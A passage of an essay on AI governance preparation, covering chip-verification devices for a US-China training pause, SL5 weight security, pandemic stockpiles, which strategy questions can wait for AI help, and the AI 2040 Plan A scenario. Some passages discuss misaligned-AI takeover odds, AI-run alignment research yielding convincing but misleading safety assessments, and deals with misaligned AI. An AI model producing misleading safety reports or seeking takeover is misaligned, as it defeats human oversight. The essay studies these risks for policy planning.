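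Both estimates assume that people are doing the work. In August 2026, Tom Milton estimated in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* that only about 15 engineers in the world were working on it full time, and that total spending so far was under £15 million. Milton runs Amodo, an engineering company that would benefit from more funding. But even if the true numbers were several times higher, this would be a very small effort. If "serious effort" means something much larger, most of Harack and colleagues' five years may still lie ahead.

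Some of the hardware exists as prototypes. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* describes a pilot system the company is building on a rack of Nvidia chips. The system repeats some of a data centre's computations to check whether the owner has described them truthfully. Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification devices and publishes the results, including the failures. Engineers would still have to make these systems work across whole data centres whose owners might be trying to cheat.

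The engineering estimates also leave out most of the diplomacy. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic as saying that the trust and infrastructure behind earlier verification regimes, such as the one for the INF Treaty, took decades to build. *AI 2040* calls for delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported, and a verification programme under that plan would have to establish both trust and infrastructure.

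Inspections would avoid much of the engineering delay. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of Scher and Thiergart's report suggests modeling them on the START nuclear treaties, under which each side's inspectors visited the other's sites. Visits could begin almost at once, but they require a tighter and more detailed agreement, so F may grow while C shrinks.

### Protecting model weights from governments

Security specialists rank the protection of AI models from Security Level 1, which stops amateurs, to Security Level 5 (SL5), which should plausibly stop a top-priority operation by the most capable governments. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the attacker as the equivalent of a thousand people with methods years ahead of those publicly known, a budget of up to $1 billion, and several years to work.

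The task force's draft, published in March, covers only the requirements with long lead times. Companies would need shielded buildings, a network with no connection to the outside world, and staff who had passed much stricter checks. They would also need chips that protect a model even if an attacker controls the computer around them. Chip makers take years to develop such features, so a company has to ask for them while the chips are still being designed. The task force thinks companies have to start now to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

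The task force wants a company to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. The preparation takes years, but if somebody funds it before the decision, the remaining work might fit within the warning time.

Other estimates are similar. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), Nevo wrote that the United States was still years away from being able to protect its AI systems against hostile governments, and proposed a two-to-three-year national programme. Nevo thought no existing facility could both defend a frontier system against such attackers and make full use of it. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk about the task force, Thiergart gave a target of three years but argued that the work needed to happen in one or two. Thiergart thought the effort was already about three years late, and that American security clearances took too long for the AI industry.

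All of these people know the field well, but they are judging something nobody has built. Their estimates are also not independent, because Thiergart co-leads the task force and co-wrote the estimates for verification hardware.

There is some evidence that a more limited version could be ready sooner. According to RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026), companies or governments could already build SL5 data centres with proven technology if they used them only to run finished models. These centres would have fixed software, few connections and restricted physical access. They would suit a government that wanted to use an AI model for national security, but not a company whose researchers change their code every day. The draft standard, however, is mainly for companies close to automating AI research. Even the simpler centres need detailed design, prototypes and construction.

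Companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on ordinary data centres. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* warns that these are not on track to withstand advanced attacks by governments. Companies that want better protection later may have to rebuild or replace many of them.

### Biological monitoring and stockpiles

AI might help somebody start a pandemic, and the COVID vaccines show how long one defence can take to prepare. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and the United States authorised the first vaccine eleven months later. Moderna had settled on its vaccine's design within days of seeing the genome. Trials, manufacturing and approval took nearly all of the remaining time, so an AI that designed vaccines instantly would have saved less than a week. MacAskill and Moorhouse likewise expect AI to speed up drug development less than mathematics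 or computer science, because drug development depends on slow experiments.

Monitoring also started late. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention launched its national system for detecting the virus in wastewater in September 2020, about eight months after the first confirmed American case, and took longer to extend it across the country. Stockpiles need to be built early for a different reason. Supplies that are easy to buy in a quiet year become almost impossible to buy when every country wants them. The United States handed out much of its national mask reserve during the 2009 flu pandemic and had not replaced it by 2020.

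These dates are much firmer than the estimates for chips and data centres because they record what happened. It is less clear how well they apply to an engineered disease. Vaccine researchers had worked on related coronaviruses for years before 2020, and they might not have that head start next time. But countries that kept their monitoring systems and factories running could respond faster.

### When starting early does harm

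MacAskill and Moorhouse compare preparation to home insurance, which nobody can buy once a fire has started. They think much preparation costs little if it turns out to be unnecessary. That is probably true of training civil servants, but not of building full-scale SL5 data centres, which Nevo expects to cost tens of billions of dollars. A company that builds them early may also build the wrong thing.

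Thiergart and colleagues want companies to start now, but they have not settled some basic requirements. For example, they don't know whether any encrypted connection between distant sites can keep out the most capable governments. If none can, companies would have to move large amounts of data on physical drives, which might make it impractical to train one model across several sites. A company that had just built two secure sites a thousand miles apart might then be unable to use them together.

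Verification has the same problem. Scher and Thiergart focused on detecting large pre-training runs, the first and usually most expensive stage of training, but acknowledged that later agreements might need to cover other stages or the use of finished models. If they do, a device that can detect only pre-training could be ready on time and still be of little use.

Uncertainty about the design is a good reason to wait if there is time to spare. Suppose a measure takes 24 months to build, and a pilot project will show within six months which design is right. If nobody needs the measure for 36 months, the builders can wait for the pilot and still finish six months early. If they need it in 24 months, waiting guarantees that it will be six months late. Starting at once on the best guess, with a 70 percent chance that the guess is right, gives a 70 percent chance of being on time. (These numbers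 are invented too.)

Builders can often avoid the choice by starting with what every design requires, such as a site, a power supply and vetted staff. Nevo recommends small prototype centres that only run models, so that engineers can solve design problems before full-scale construction. In an emergency, these centres could also protect a model that turned out to be dangerous after training.

A measure that works as designed may also do harm. Baker and colleagues warn that verification systems could leak secrets, hold back innovation and concentrate power. If a device can shut down chips as well as monitor them, they suggest requiring several parties to approve its use. This safeguard must be designed in from the start, because whoever controls a finished device may not want to share control.

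Starting early can also provoke a rival. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the United States could tighten export restrictions on AI chips well before any agreement, so that fewer countries hold the chips and fewer governments have to join it. They add that this might push China to expand its chip production faster, though they don't know by how much. A larger supply outside American control would make chips harder to track, the problem the restrictions were meant to solve. The formula has no term for this effect because it treats the rival's behaviour as independent of the preparation.

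Some early steps are less threatening. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists tested methods of measuring nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in the Joint Verification Experiment. Around the same time, Britain practised weapons inspections at its own sensitive sites to see whether it could prove compliance without revealing secrets. Milton wants Britain to run similar experiments in AI data centres. These experiments would not take chips away from China, and Chinese engineers could take part. But they would not help locate chips that companies have already sold, which gets harder with every year of sales.

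## What can be left to later, more capable AI

Few people work on AI strategy, the study of what governments, companies and others should do about the arrival of advanced AI, so they have to choose which questions to study first. A researcher who spends this year on space law can't also spend it on the terms of a pause in AI development between the United States and China. *Which questions can't we punt?* (Cotton-Barratt, Hadshar and Vaintrob, Forethought, February 2026) proposes generally leaving, or "punting", a question to future AI unless somebody will need the answer before that AI is available.

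### The just-in-time argument

Researchers don't have time to answer every open question about AI strategy. At some point AI will greatly increase humanity's capacity for this work, and more people will probably be paying attention too. What a researcher adds today will then be a tiny share of the total. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore conclude that research done now matters mainly if it informs decisions people must make before that point, or if it makes AI's help with strategy arrive sooner or work better.

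An example with invented numbers shows how large the loss could be. Suppose progress on a question grows with the logarithm of the work done on it, so every doubling of the work adds the same amount. If people have done ten years of work, an eleventh adds ln(11/10), or about 0.095 units. If AI later does the equivalent of another thousand years, the extra human year only raises the total from 1,010 to 1,011, which adds about 0.001 units, roughly a hundredth of what it would have added without AI.

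The argument for leaving some problems to later AI depends on AI progress being fairly continuous, with small transformations before big ones. People facing the hardest decisions about superintelligence would then already have weaker AI to help them, which they might not have in a very abrupt takeoff.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues draw the boundary a month or two after capacity for strategic research reaches 100 times today's, so that the new capacity has time to produce something. (At that pace, one month yields about as much as eight years of present work.) Their "eyeballed guess" in February was that this would happen in about five years, or early 2031, but they thought it could take anywhere from 18 months to 15 years.

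Nobody knows in what order AI's abilities will arrive. If AI becomes good at strategy late, a great deal may happen before the boundary, and people will have to make many more decisions without its help.

### What to keep and what to postpone

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues assume that any question about the later stages of the transition can wait unless they find a reason to work on it now. They apply this approach to several fields.

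| Field | Leave until later | Work on now |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Legal systems for living alongside superintelligent agents | Rules for weaker AI systems |
| Alignment | Much of the work on aligning or governing superintelligence directly | Risks from the AI of the next few years, and systems safe enough to trust with later problems |
| Coups | Defences against coups that only very strong AI makes possible | Nearer-term concentration of power, and coalitions to guard against later coups |
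| Space | How to divide up galaxies and enforce the division | Some concepts and a rough look at what might happen first |
| Deals with AI | What goals a misaligned AI would need in order to accept a deal | Whether AI systems able to make deals will exist before people want to make them |
| AI welfare | How exactly companies should respond to AI systems' reports about themselves | When AI systems might deserve moral concern, and which early choices would be hard to undo |

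The legal work can wait because it should be much easier later, with help from AI and better information about the world the laws will govern. It also isn't clear that people and superintelligent agents will live under anything like today's kinds of law. Deciding how to divide galaxies can wait because nobody will have to do it until well after the boundary.

Postponing work on superintelligence is more controversial, since many people in the field regard it as the central problem. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues object that some of this work seems to assume superintelligence will appear in a world otherwise much like ours. Karnofsky's nearcasting makes a similar assumption about transformative AI, so the objection partly applies to it too. But most of what he wanted his fictional company to do, such as testing safety measures and improving security, concerns the AI of its own time and would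 belong in the right-hand column. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also accept that working directly on superintelligence could be reasonable on some views of the future.

One question they would not leave to later AI is which of society's checks and balances will stop working once AI does much of the work in government and the economy. People have to predict these failures and make repairs beforehand, because the institutions that would normally make the repairs may be the ones that fail.

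They would also have people work now on some very abstract questions, such as what kind of thing an AI system is. AI may learn to do research with existing concepts before it can invent good new ones, in which case better concepts would stay useful for longer. One reader of the essay doubted that this work was worth the effort, because it is slow and hard to evaluate.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest a small scenario exercise for finding more questions that cannot wait. You imagine that you are a year into an intelligence explosion and things have gone badly wrong, then ask what you wish you had understood earlier. They are sceptical of working backwards from much later stages, because the reasoning has to pass through several eras in which people will have options nobody can now foresee. If they are right, a detailed scenario is most useful for the years before the boundary.

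### How far to discount work that AI may redo

The philosopher Toby Ord replied in the comments that the argument would work if we knew for certain which topics AI would take over in time. Since we don't, he proposed a discount.

Let V be the value of some research if AI never does any appreciable work on the topic, and let p be the probability that AI does more than 100 times as much work on it before anyone needs the answer. If AI does exactly 100 times as much, and the research is then worth about a hundredth of V, its expected value today is

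(1 − p)V + pV/100.

This comes to 0.505V if p is 50 percent and 0.109V if p is 90 percent. The second term adds little, so the value falls from V to roughly (1 − p)V.

Halving the value of a topic often won't change what a person should work on. Some topics suit a researcher far better than others, and it isn't that rare for someone's best late-stage topic to be more than twice as valuable as their best early-stage one. That person should stay with the late-stage topic even if p is 50 percent. Ord therefore treats the timing of a question as an important consideration in choosing work, but doesn't use it to rule topics out.

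For the field as a whole, he assumes logarithmic returns, so the value of another year of work is inversely proportional to the total already done. The best division of effort makes another year equally valuable on every topic. Total work on equally important topics should then be proportional to 1 − p. If a topic that AI will never take over should get 100 years of work, a topic with a p of 50 percent should get 50, and one with a p of 90 percent should get 10.

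These totals include past work. If researchers have spent 15 years on the topic with a p of 90 percent, nobody should add to it until the first topic has received 150 years. So by this calculation, late-stage topics can deserve a large share of the total work even when the next researcher should work on something else.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues had already recommended a low-effort first attempt at most postponed questions, in case they are wrong about what can wait. Ord's arithmetic supports doing considerably more than that, especially on topics that are unusually important or easier to make progress on.

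Ord was unsure how much depends on his simplification that AI does either an overwhelming amount of work or almost none, but it probably doesn't matter much. Under logarithmic returns, if AI multiplies the total work on a topic by m, an extra year of human work keeps 1/m of its value. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that AI adds nothing, a 30 percent chance that it multiplies the total by ten, and a 30 percent chance that it multiplies it by a hundred. The work then keeps 0.4 + 0.03 + 0.003 of its value, or about 43 percent, and nearly all of this comes from the chance that AI adds nothing.

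### Which futures offer more influence

Owen Cotton-Barratt agreed with the mathematics but doubted that a discount was the best way to think about the choice. If research on a late-stage topic is useful mainly in futures where AI's help doesn't come in time, researchers should picture those futures explicitly and plan for them. In such a future, one company might keep its best models to itself, or AI might be very good at engineering but poor at judgement. Advice for these futures might differ considerably from advice for a world full of capable AI advisers.

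The value of working on a topic now also depends on how much research could achieve in futures without timely help. Cotton-Barratt thinks these futures look significantly worse, but a bad situation may offer either more influence or less. Suppose p is 50 percent. If research does twice as much good in these futures as in an average one, that offsets the discount and the topic keeps its full value. If they are so chaotic that research does only half as much good, the topic keeps a quarter of its value. Cotton-Barratt is unsure which futures offer more influence, and suspects that this matters more than the size of the discount.

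It may also be possible to change p. Suppose things go well 70 percent of the time if AI's help with strategy arrives before the big decisions and 50 percent of the time if it doesn't. Raising p by five percentage points then improves the overall chance of a good outcome by one percentage point. Ord agreed that work to raise p could be important, and added that its value is easier to see if one treats the arrival of AI's help as uncertain.

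They still disagreed about how high p can go. Ord thinks it is hard to get above 90 percent for more than a few topics. People outside the AI companies may not have access to the best tools. Decision-makers may need an answer earlier than expected, because new ideas take time to be accepted. And AI may master engineering well before it masters philosophy.

Cotton-Barratt replied that some things people will eventually want to do are far harder than others, so people will have a long time to think before anyone can do the harder ones. Someone before the Industrial Revolution could reasonably have predicted that humanity would be much better at thinking about space by the time anyone reached the Moon. He also expects people to build AI tools for strategy fairly early, because the idea is obvious and many people will want them.

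The disagreement has large consequences because small changes in p affect the value of present work most when p is high. Raising p from 50 to 55 percent lowers that value by about a tenth, while raising it from 90 to 95 percent nearly halves it. Cotton-Barratt's analogy is convincing for dividing up galaxies but less convincing for a coup, because someone planning one has a reason to act before everybody else has good AI advice.

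### Work that thinking cannot finish

Another reader pointed out that strategy is about as purely intellectual as work can be. But biological monitoring also needs laboratories and equipment, and a political coalition needs people who have come to trust one another. Postponing monitoring and coalition-building is risky, especially if the later stages of the transition move fast.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues partly agree. They would start building some coalitions now, and they don't expect everyone to defer quickly to an AI's strategic advice. But delays in carrying out a plan also affect the research behind it, because work that depends on a strategic question can't begin until somebody answers that question.

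Suppose a country will need a new biological monitoring system in 2033, and the system takes three years to build. The government has to decide in 2030 what it should detect. If AI multiplies strategic research a hundredfold in 2031, that will be a year too late to inform the decision, even though the system isn't needed until 2033. Likewise, it may be urgent to decide which stages of AI training a treaty should cover, even if the treaty is years away, because the design of the verification devices depends on that decision.

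A question can be left to AI only if AI will be able to answer it before the work that depends on the answer has to begin. A scenario can help estimate when that work has to begin.

### Why success in mathematics may not carry over

AI now writes most of the leading AI companies' code and produces major new results in mathematics. Tom Davidson of Forethought argued in November that the recent evidence for shorter timelines also makes an intelligence explosion more likely.

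p depends on whether AI can help with strategy before the decisions that need it. An earlier date for advanced AI doesn't by itself raise p, because those decisions may also come earlier. An intelligence explosion could make timely help less likely if companies direct their AI systems mostly at AI research. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) raises a similar worry about science in general, that AI might automate it too late in an intelligence explosion to leave enough time for alignment.

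Some recent evidence favours a high p. James Tillman explained in Forethought's newsletter *ForeWord* in November that early reasoning models probably stopped improving on a task once they had used about as much computing power on it as on a single task in training. Some newer models keep improving well beyond that point. Tillman thinks AI companies began to master this only within the past year, and perhaps only in some fields. Where it works, someone with an important question could use a hundred or even ten thousand times as much computing power on it as the model used on any one task in training. If this worked for strategy, research on it might quickly increase a hundredfold once someone was willing to pay.

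But Tillman expects the method to work best where incremental progress is easy to recognise, as in mathematics and computer security. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, so a model can try thousands of approaches and keep the one that succeeds. Nobody can check in that way whether a pause between the United States and China would survive a change of president. Such a pause may happen only once, years after the advice, and even then it may be unclear whether the advice was good. Tillman still thinks the method will probably spread to new fields as AI gets better at detecting small differences in quality.

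Alignment research contains both kinds of problem. In *Three types of automated alignment work* (2026), Cotton-Barratt distinguishes three kinds of work: designing and running experiments, conceptual research that relies on theory and judgement, and making a particular AI system more aligned. He considers experiments the most obvious fit for current AI. Research on AI strategy is mostly conceptual, so AI's ability to run experiments is little evidence of how soon it will be good at strategy.

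Another danger is that AI will produce plenty of strategic research, much of it wrong. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems doing alignment research could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments, even if none of them is trying to sabotage the work. One reason is that alignment research includes many "fuzzy tasks", which are hard to supervise. Strategy probably has an even larger share of these. A minister who receives a hundred times as many reports but can't tell which are sound may be no better informed than before.

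So p should be the probability that AI does good work in time and that the people who need it can get it and recognise that it is good. Suppose there is a 95 percent chance that AI does a hundred times as much strategic research before a decision, a 70 percent chance that this research is good and people can tell it is, and a 90 percent chance that it reaches the right people early enough to use. If each figure assumes that the earlier conditions are met, p is 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 60 percent. Research done today would then keep about 40 percent of its value, rather than the 5 or 6 percent we would estimate from the quantity of AI research alone.

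No one knows the real figures, but the most likely point of failure may well be the quality of AI's work and people's ability to judge it. Carlsmith is most optimistic about automating alignment research that people can check with experiments or formal methods, and hopes that a huge amount of it would help to automate conceptual research safely. That might help with strategy too, though it would take time. Meanwhile, people could answer some of the postponed questions themselves, partly to learn what a good answer looks like. One reader of the Forethought essay compared this to hiring, which is easier when you know how to do the job well yourself.

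## Testing a plan by writing out how it would succeed

If a plan has to start before AI is good at strategy, people have to judge for themselves whether it would work. In October 2025 the AI Futures Project proposed doing this through "scenario scrutiny", which means trying to write a plausible, detailed story in which the plan makes the world better. The project thinks many proposals for handling AGI fail this test, because the writer soon runs into difficulties that the proposals' supporters never mentioned.

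### The procedure

The writer must first state the proposal precisely enough that somebody could carry it out, then suppose that they do and work out what happens next. At each step, the writer also checks that the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every government and company has already done whatever serves it best, given what the others are doing. If one of them passes up an obvious advantage, the writer must find a reason or change the story.

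A story of how the plan succeeds will probably depend on something that does not exist yet, such as a law or a machine. The writer goes back, adds the work of creating it early enough for it to be ready, and checks that the rest of the story still makes sense. If nobody in the story has a reason to do that work, the plan's supporters may need to do it themselves.

One reader of the project's essay objected that the equilibrium question is useless for leaders who act on whim, citing Donald Trump's tariffs. The project had already allowed that people may act against their own interests, for instance out of ignorance, as long as the writer explains why. This works less well for an erratic leader than for a predictably stubborn one, because a writer can justify almost any plot by having an erratic leader change his mind.

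Scenario scrutiny starts from one plan and looks for a future in which it works, whereas Shell's scenario planning explores several futures. The project compares scenario scrutiny to planning an invasion, where a general has to say which army will take which city and how the enemy will probably respond. The two methods overlap in practice, because someone testing a plan should also ask what happens if alignment is much harder than expected, or if China has time to build its own chip industry, and each answer starts another scenario.

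### What the test can expose

Writing out how a plan would succeed shows that some proposals have very little content. Many people would applaud a call for the democratic, multinational development of AGI, but someone writing the scenario has to decide which countries take part, who holds the model weights and what happens when the members disagree. The person who made the call may not have thought about any of this.

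Other plans depend on a bad analogy. Workers who lost their jobs to earlier machines mostly found new kinds of work, so a government might plan to retrain the people whose jobs AI takes. In a story where AI can do all office work, the office workers move into manual jobs or jobs where customers want a human. The writer then has to ask how many such jobs there are and how soon automated researchers could build robots to do the manual ones, because retraining is a poor plan if AI can soon do the new jobs too.

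A plan may also leave out what to do after reaching its goal. Many people want the United States to beat China to AGI, and the essayist Gwern, whom the project quotes, asks what America would do with its lead of perhaps a year. After winning the race, a president would still have to choose among options such as sabotaging Chinese AI, selling China a licence, or simply enjoying the economic growth until China caught up.

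Proposals for treaties often get incentives wrong. A writer can easily have both countries sign an agreement on AI safety and forget that they were racing each other just before signing and are probably still looking for a way out of the agreement.

The test can also show that a proposal misses the main problem. Suppose Congress makes AI companies strictly liable for the harm their systems do, and events then follow *AI 2027*. OpenBrain is using Agent-4 to do research 50 times faster and does not know whether it is aligned, while DeepCent is two months behind. The law may have prevented some risky products earlier, but it does little to help OpenBrain decide whether to shut Agent-4 down. Someone who worries mostly about criminals misusing AI might reply that this is the wrong scenario, because in the one they worry about, the courts still work and companies still fear them. The project accepts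 that reply, and also accepts that a modest measure need not save the world by itself. Supporters of such a measure should look for a scenario in which it changes the outcome, then ask how likely that scenario is and how much they had to contrive events to produce it.

The remaining fault is inconsistency, and the project's example is its own draft about a pause between the United States and China.

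### The pause that nobody could check

Suppose the two governments in that draft have just signed. Each now has companies with expensive chips that they aren't allowed to use for training, and each suspects that the other is secretly letting one of its companies keep training.

A country's incentive to cheat on the deal depends on the chance of getting caught. Let G be what it gains by cheating undetected, L what it loses if the other side finds out, and d the chance of detection. A country can expect to lose by cheating if dL is greater than (1 − d)G, which means that d must be above G/(G + L). If countries expect AI to be more powerful, G is larger and d must be higher. If an undetected lead in AI is worth four times as much as a country would lose from the deal's collapse, each side needs more than an 80 percent chance of catching the other. If it is worth nine times as much, each needs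 more than 90 percent.

Inspectors could achieve a high d by checking that data centres are switched off, but companies earn most of their money by running finished models for customers. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh expects the leading companies to be extremely powerful by the time anyone needs to verify a deal, and to lobby hard against any plan to unplug their chips. A pause would be much easier to accept if data centres could keep running approved models while a device prevented them from training new ones.

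The governments in the draft had no such device, so the forecasters went back and added their crash programme. They called it an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", after the 2020 American programme that paid to manufacture COVID vaccines before anyone knew whether they would work.

The new episode needs to be checked as carefully as the old one. Somebody has to pay for the crash programme before there is a deal, and probably before most politicians want one. AI companies have little commercial reason to build a device that stops them from training models. Marsh, who worked closely with the project, therefore suggests that the US government fund the devices and then test them in small American data centres. Once the devices work, the government could require new data centres to be able to switch quickly to running models without training them.

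Verification is therefore now one of the project's priorities. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that he had recommended grants to organisations building verification technology.

### *AI 2040: Plan A*

The finished scenario came out on 9 July 2026. According to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), Thomas Larsen led the work and had the final say on its content. His five co-authors include Kokotajlo and Lifland. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as essentially an arms control deal. The United States and China regulate frontier AI together, so that both can take the time to make it safe without worrying that the other will cut corners and race ahead.

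In the story, AI is the biggest issue in the 2028 presidential election. The following year, the president proposes a deal to China. China accepts because it also fears job losses and uncontrolled AI, and because it is losing the race and would be better off with an enforced tie.

The first year's measures are crude. Companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) or their equivalent, worth about $100 million, declare them publicly, and so do the factories that make the chips. Each country sends inspectors to the other. About 1 percent of the chips sold cannot be traced from the records. Analysts find half of these by locating data centres on satellite images, and the governments offer money and an amnesty to people who report the rest. All new training stops, and the two countries fit devices to each other's data centres to check that it has.

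Training restarts in 2030, but in public, which the project calls total research transparency. Companies serve customers from one kind of data centre, and train models and do research in another. Customers' conversations stay as private as they are today. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that limiting the bandwidth between the chips in the customer centres would make them extremely inefficient for training. In the research centres, inspectors from several countries make sure that everything is logged and published. The companies publish their methods but keep the model weights secret, because a terrorist could download published weights and remove the model's safeguards.

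This should make it easier to see whether anybody is breaking the rules, and it lets outside scientists study how a model came to misbehave. It also makes it harder for a company to give a chatbot a hidden political agenda. Because every company can read the leaders' methods, dozens of companies in many countries catch up, which prevents any one company or president from controlling all the most capable AI.

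The AI Futures Project's scenario includes an episode about the obvious drawback of publishing everything. Researchers see a way to build AI that learns on the job from little data, which would be very valuable, and companies and nonprofits around the world quickly notice. But the safety checks depend on studying a model before its release, and a model that keeps learning could change afterwards. Any secret AI project could also benefit from reading about the idea. The whole argument over what to do takes place in public. A summary of Plan A could have left this problem out, but writing the story year by year made it hard to avoid.

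In the scenario, AI reaches the level of top human experts in every field in 2035, and the countries pause there to work on alignment. They resume a careful advance towards superintelligence in 2040. The AI Futures Project says superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal. That date is Larsen's median, and Kokotajlo expects things to move faster. According to Hamamoto, superintelligence arrives in early 2031 in the project's own account of an unrestrained race.

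### What must exist before the deal

Working backwards from 2029 gives a list of things that somebody has to build or organise beforehand. Most of the items in the table below come from Marsh or the scenario, but the starting dates do not. They assume two years for new devices, which is the upper end of Alexander's estimate, and one year to vet and train staff, which is a guess.

| What must exist | Purpose | Ready by | Latest start |
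|---|---|---|---|
| A registry of AI chips, with their owners and locations | To check each country's declarations | Early 2029 | Now, since every year's sales add chips to trace |
| Draft terms for a narrow deal, and regular contact between officials | To give the president something to propose | Early 2029 | 2027 |
| A retrofit that restricts a data centre to running approved models | To pause training without cutting off customers | Mid-2029 | Mid-2027 |
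| Trial installations in small data centres | To find faults before a rival relies on the retrofit | Early 2029 | When the first prototype works |
| A few thousand vetted installers and auditors | To fit the retrofits and check them | Mid-2029 | Mid-2028 |
| Equipment to log and publish research | To restart training in the open | Early 2030 | Early 2028 |
| A means of disabling or destroying new data centres | To undo the build-up if the deal fails | Before the first new centre opens | Before anyone chooses its site |

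The registry needs no new technology. Marsh thinks American intelligence agencies could find a high proportion of the world's AI chips without foreign help, because the data centres holding them are large and hot. The government can probably also use existing powers to demand information from American owners. The retrofit is harder but need not be expensive. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* estimates that the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, and that each new data centre would cost perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent more.

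Some of these dates are more flexible than they look. If the retrofit is late, the countries can still begin by using declarations and inspectors and shutting down more than they would like. Hamamoto reports that in a one-page summary the project added in September, the countries pause training while better verification is still being developed. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* would still recommend the plan if progress on verification were slow, although it accepts that this would make the plan riskier and more expensive.

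Other dates in the table may be too late. In July Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that his median for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. On that view there is about an even chance that the intelligence explosion starts before the president in the story takes office, and every date in the table would have to be at least a year earlier. In August 2026, before that president would take office, IFP recommended that the United States use its existing AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

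### The other plans

At the decision in 2029, the project also sketches four other courses that the United States could take. Plan D is what happens by default, with the companies racing each other at nearly full speed. Under Plan C, America uses up some of its lead over China, probably a few months, to work on safety. Plan B is similar, except that America also sabotages Chinese AI to make the lead longer, by cyberattack or even by military strikes. Plan S is to shut it all down, which means halting frontier development for at least a few years. (Marsh's essay is older and uses some of the letters differently.)

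Lifland estimated how well each plan would turn out if the United States attempted it from early 2029, and five of the authors gave odds that each plan will happen. Hamamoto reports the figures. C+ is a version of Plan C in which the government imposes the delay through domestic regulation.

| Plan | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Chance of a "great future" | Authors' odds that it happens |
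|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: slow down by regulation | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: burn the lead | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |
| S: shut it all down | not estimated | not estimated | not given separately |

80,000 Hours gives slightly higher odds for Plan A or something like it, 5 to 20 percent. Either way, the authors recommend a course that they think is unlikely. This can make sense if a campaign could make Plan A more likely. If it moved 10 percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A, then by Lifland's figures the overall chance of avoiding an AI takeover would rise by 0.1 × (72 − 25), or 4.7 points. That would be a huge effect for a campaign, although it might be impossible for anyone to move 10 points.

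These numbers are judgements by people who had just spent months writing the case for Plan A, and Lifland says he is not at all confident in the exact values. The ranking of A above D is firmer, because the authors share it despite disagreeing widely about Plan D. Kokotajlo gives the world a 10 percent chance of avoiding takeover under Plan D, while Ryan Greenblatt, another co-author, gives it 55 percent. None of them goes below 70 percent for Plan A, so even Greenblatt rates it at least 15 points higher than Plan D.

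The choice between Plan A and Plan S, a shutdown, is much closer. The authors think a shutdown might be the better plan. It is simpler, so inexpert regulators would find it harder to botch. They prefer Plan A mainly because they expect any deal to break down eventually, and a shutdown would leave researchers with less progress on safety when the race resumed. Someone who expects the deal to last, or who doubts that more capable AI would help much with safety research, should lean towards Plan S.

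The project also wrote short stories for Plans B, C and D. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that negotiations fail in all three because the United States will not let China verify American compliance. Better monitoring devices could help if they revealed less than a foreign inspector would. But some American officials might refuse any Chinese monitoring, however little the devices revealed.

### Who makes America's choices

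In the scenario, America makes only good choices. Everybody else, as Alexander explains, behaves naturally and tries to thwart America whenever that benefits them. The writers expect strong opposition from the leading AI companies, which stand to lose much of their power, yet in the story the companies do not prevent the deal. Their method requires them to ask whether everyone is following their incentives, but the writers set that question aside at the most important moment.

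*AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, by Friedman, argues that a US president cannot simply reorganise the AI industry, because private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls spending, and the courts will hear the companies' objections. Friedman thinks *AI 2040* also oversimplifies Chinese politics, because it ignores the chance that AI will give the Communist Party even more power at home. The objection about China may matter less for the deal, since Plan A would still leave Chinese leaders with very capable AI.

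One reply is that a recommendation has to assume somebody follows it. A doctor who explains what will happen if a patient takes a medicine is not predicting that the patient will take it. The project presents Plan A as a recommendation and only its effects as predictions, and it considers it unlikely that anyone will carry out the plan.

That is a fair answer for a single decision, but Plan A needs good decisions for eleven years. The United States will hold presidential elections in 2032 and 2036, before the alignment work is done. Suppose each winner has an 80 percent chance of keeping to the deal. The deal then has a 64 percent chance (0.8 × 0.8) of surviving both elections, even if China complies fully. The scenario would test the plan harder if the United States followed it well at first and then elected a president who wanted to leave the deal.

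There has been some movement towards the plan since it appeared. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he was encouraged by the July letter from employees of AI companies and by the response of OpenAI and Anthropic, which he said had more or less endorsed it. But supporting a government's ability to slow AI down is much easier than letting Chinese auditors into an American data centre.

Kokotajlo also may regret that hardly anything important happens in the published story before the deal with China, apart from modest reforms such as a transparency law in 2027. He now thinks that serious domestic regulation should come first, partly because it would be easier to achieve and partly because China is more likely to join a system that already works. As before, the writers have to fix the story by adding a missing step earlier.

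In August, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed some ways to slow American AI companies. One, according to Hamamoto, is to let companies automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Another is to make them use perhaps 70 percent of their computing power to serve customers. The project argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because they would have less capable American models to learn from and fewer new algorithms to steal. Whether this plan passes the test depends on how much Chinese progress comes from copying. If most of it does not, America would be giving up its lead before it had a deal. The project admits that these proposals are less polished than *AI 2040*.

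### How long a deal could last

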